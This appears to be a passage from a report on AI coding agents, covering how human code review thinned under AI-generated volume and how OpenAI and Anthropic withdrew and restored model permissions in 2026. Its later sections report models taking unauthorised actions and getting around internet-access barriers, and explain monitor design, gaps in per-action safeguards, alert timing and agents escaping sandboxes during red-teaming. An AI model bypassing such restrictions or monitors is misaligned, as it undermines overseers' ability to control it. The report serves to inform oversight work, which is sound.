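| What the team does | Time per review | Waiting after 10 days | Pull requests no person reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews everything carefully | 30 minutes | 130 | None |
| Reviews everything faster | 17 minutes | None | None |
| Lets automation approve the excess | 30 minutes | None | 13 of 31 |

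How often new work arrives determines how long the reviewers can spend on each decision without falling behind. Unlike the crew of a ship facing a series of missiles, they can take longer without immediate harm. But their colleagues then have to wait for code they need, and managers who count merged pull requests see the total fall behind the target. The reviewers can clear the queue by looking less closely or by giving some of their authority to a machine. Hiring or training more reviewers would also help, as would asking the agents for less code.

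At the company in the study, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Late in the period, the company began accepting some pull requests with only automated approval. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, and about half received human approval without any comment.

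The typical reviewer's approvals without comments roughly doubled, while the number of reviews in which she wrote comments stayed at about three a month. A careful reading that finds nothing wrong can also end in an approval without comments, but it seems unlikely that she found time to read twice as much code with the same care.

Delays followed the same pattern. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with substantive human review took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to the merge. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, the figure peaked at 66 hours and then fell because more of them bypassed such review.

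Reviewers still scrutinised AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-authored received about 9 per cent more human comments and took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to the end. Review therefore seems to have become thinner because of the total volume of work, and this affected human-written code as well.

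Other organisations show some of the same signs. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed public code from 224 organisations, mostly prominent AI developers. People reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor instead of by pull request, so a few very productive people may account for it. Comments per line of code fell for every type of pull request, including those with no trace of AI.

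### Whether thinner review did harm

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, which are pull requests that undo earlier ones, did not become a larger share of the total. Developers were no more likely than usual to submit a bug fix after merging an AI-authored pull request, once the researchers allowed for how busy the developers were.

The researchers also describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but it fell from 91 to 85 per cent. The share of changes that developers did not merge therefore rose by about two-thirds, from 9 to 15 per cent. Reviewers may still have been rejecting poor work, or developers may have started to submit more changes that they later abandoned.

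These measures would miss slower kinds of harm. A developer reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, and a program that is hard to maintain may cause trouble years later. The study had no records of service failures or customers' complaints. Colleagues also learn what is in the code by reviewing it, so a team that skips review may be less able to step in when automation fails.

If automated review catches as many defects as human review, some of the human reviews may have been unnecessary, and keeping them would have been what Parasuraman and Riley call disuse. The evidence is not enough to tell whether it does. The company changed who reviewed its code under pressure from the volume of code, before anyone had shown that automated review was as good. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may go through without human review, and setting targets for the coverage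 and depth of review alongside targets for output.

### Taking permissions back

Developers and their employers gave agents more freedom gradually, but AI companies took some of it back abruptly. In 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic took actions that nobody had authorised, sometimes by getting around barriers to internet access. OpenAI responded three times by withdrawing permissions from its models.

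| Period in 2026 | What OpenAI withdrew | What it restored |
|---|---|---|
| Before late July | Staff access to a model built for long tasks | Limited access, with a monitor that can pause the work |
| July and August | Research use of advanced models that could run code or reach the internet; some training for two weeks | A more restricted way to run code, and other work case by case |
| September | Training, evaluation and internal tool use of its most capable models | Training and internal use from 1 October, with no internet access during training |

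The first withdrawal concerned a model that could work on its own for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that safeguards for AI assistants usually check one action at a time and either block it or ask the user to approve it. In a long task, each step can look acceptable even though the sequence leads to something the user would have refused. Even a developer who read every prompt carefully could miss this.

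OpenAI therefore added a monitor that tracks the model's work throughout a task. If the monitor detects signs that the model is bypassing a restriction, it can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company also trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks and made its actions easier to inspect. It then restored limited access for staff. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

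The new arrangement gives the user fewer decisions, each with more at stake. She is more likely to consider them carefully than if she had to approve hundreds of commands a day, provided the monitor rarely stops harmless work. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It tested the safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved before. They caught considerably more misbehaviour than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. These results are encouraging, but the test covered only kinds of misbehaviour the company already knew about.

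Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports a second, broader withdrawal, in which OpenAI stopped its advanced models from working on research tasks where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It later assessed these tasks one by one before letting them resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

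OpenAI also introduced a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. They do not have to prove that the model did something wrong. But the agent can keep working while they investigate, and at one action every 10 seconds, it could take 180 actions in that half-hour. OpenAI also allows up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, which could bring the total to 360. The rule gives staff a realistic chance to understand a problem, but only the automatic barriers can stop damage that happens quickly.

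In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and stopped using them internally with tools, after a configuration error gave a research model limited internet access. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates that incident to 2 September, but other reports say 20 September. The later date fits better with Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, which says work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

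During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these before restarting. OpenAI says it found no easy way for agents to escape while hiding their activity from its monitors.

OpenAI restored permissions much faster than the US Air Force, which still controlled Patriot missile launches 14 years after the 2003 accidents. OpenAI could repair and test its own systems within days, whereas the Air Force depended on the Army to retrain Patriot's crews and improve its equipment. OpenAI also had more reason to hurry, because the pauses delayed its main work. The security measures it adopted in the summer had already caused significant costs and delays to research.

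Anthropic also paused some of its AI work after its own incidents and had resumed most of it under new safeguards by 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

As of October 2026, OpenAI is again training its most capable models and its staff are using them again, but the models have no internet access during training. The company decides when its safeguards are good enough to restore a permission, though outsiders have begun to check those safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.
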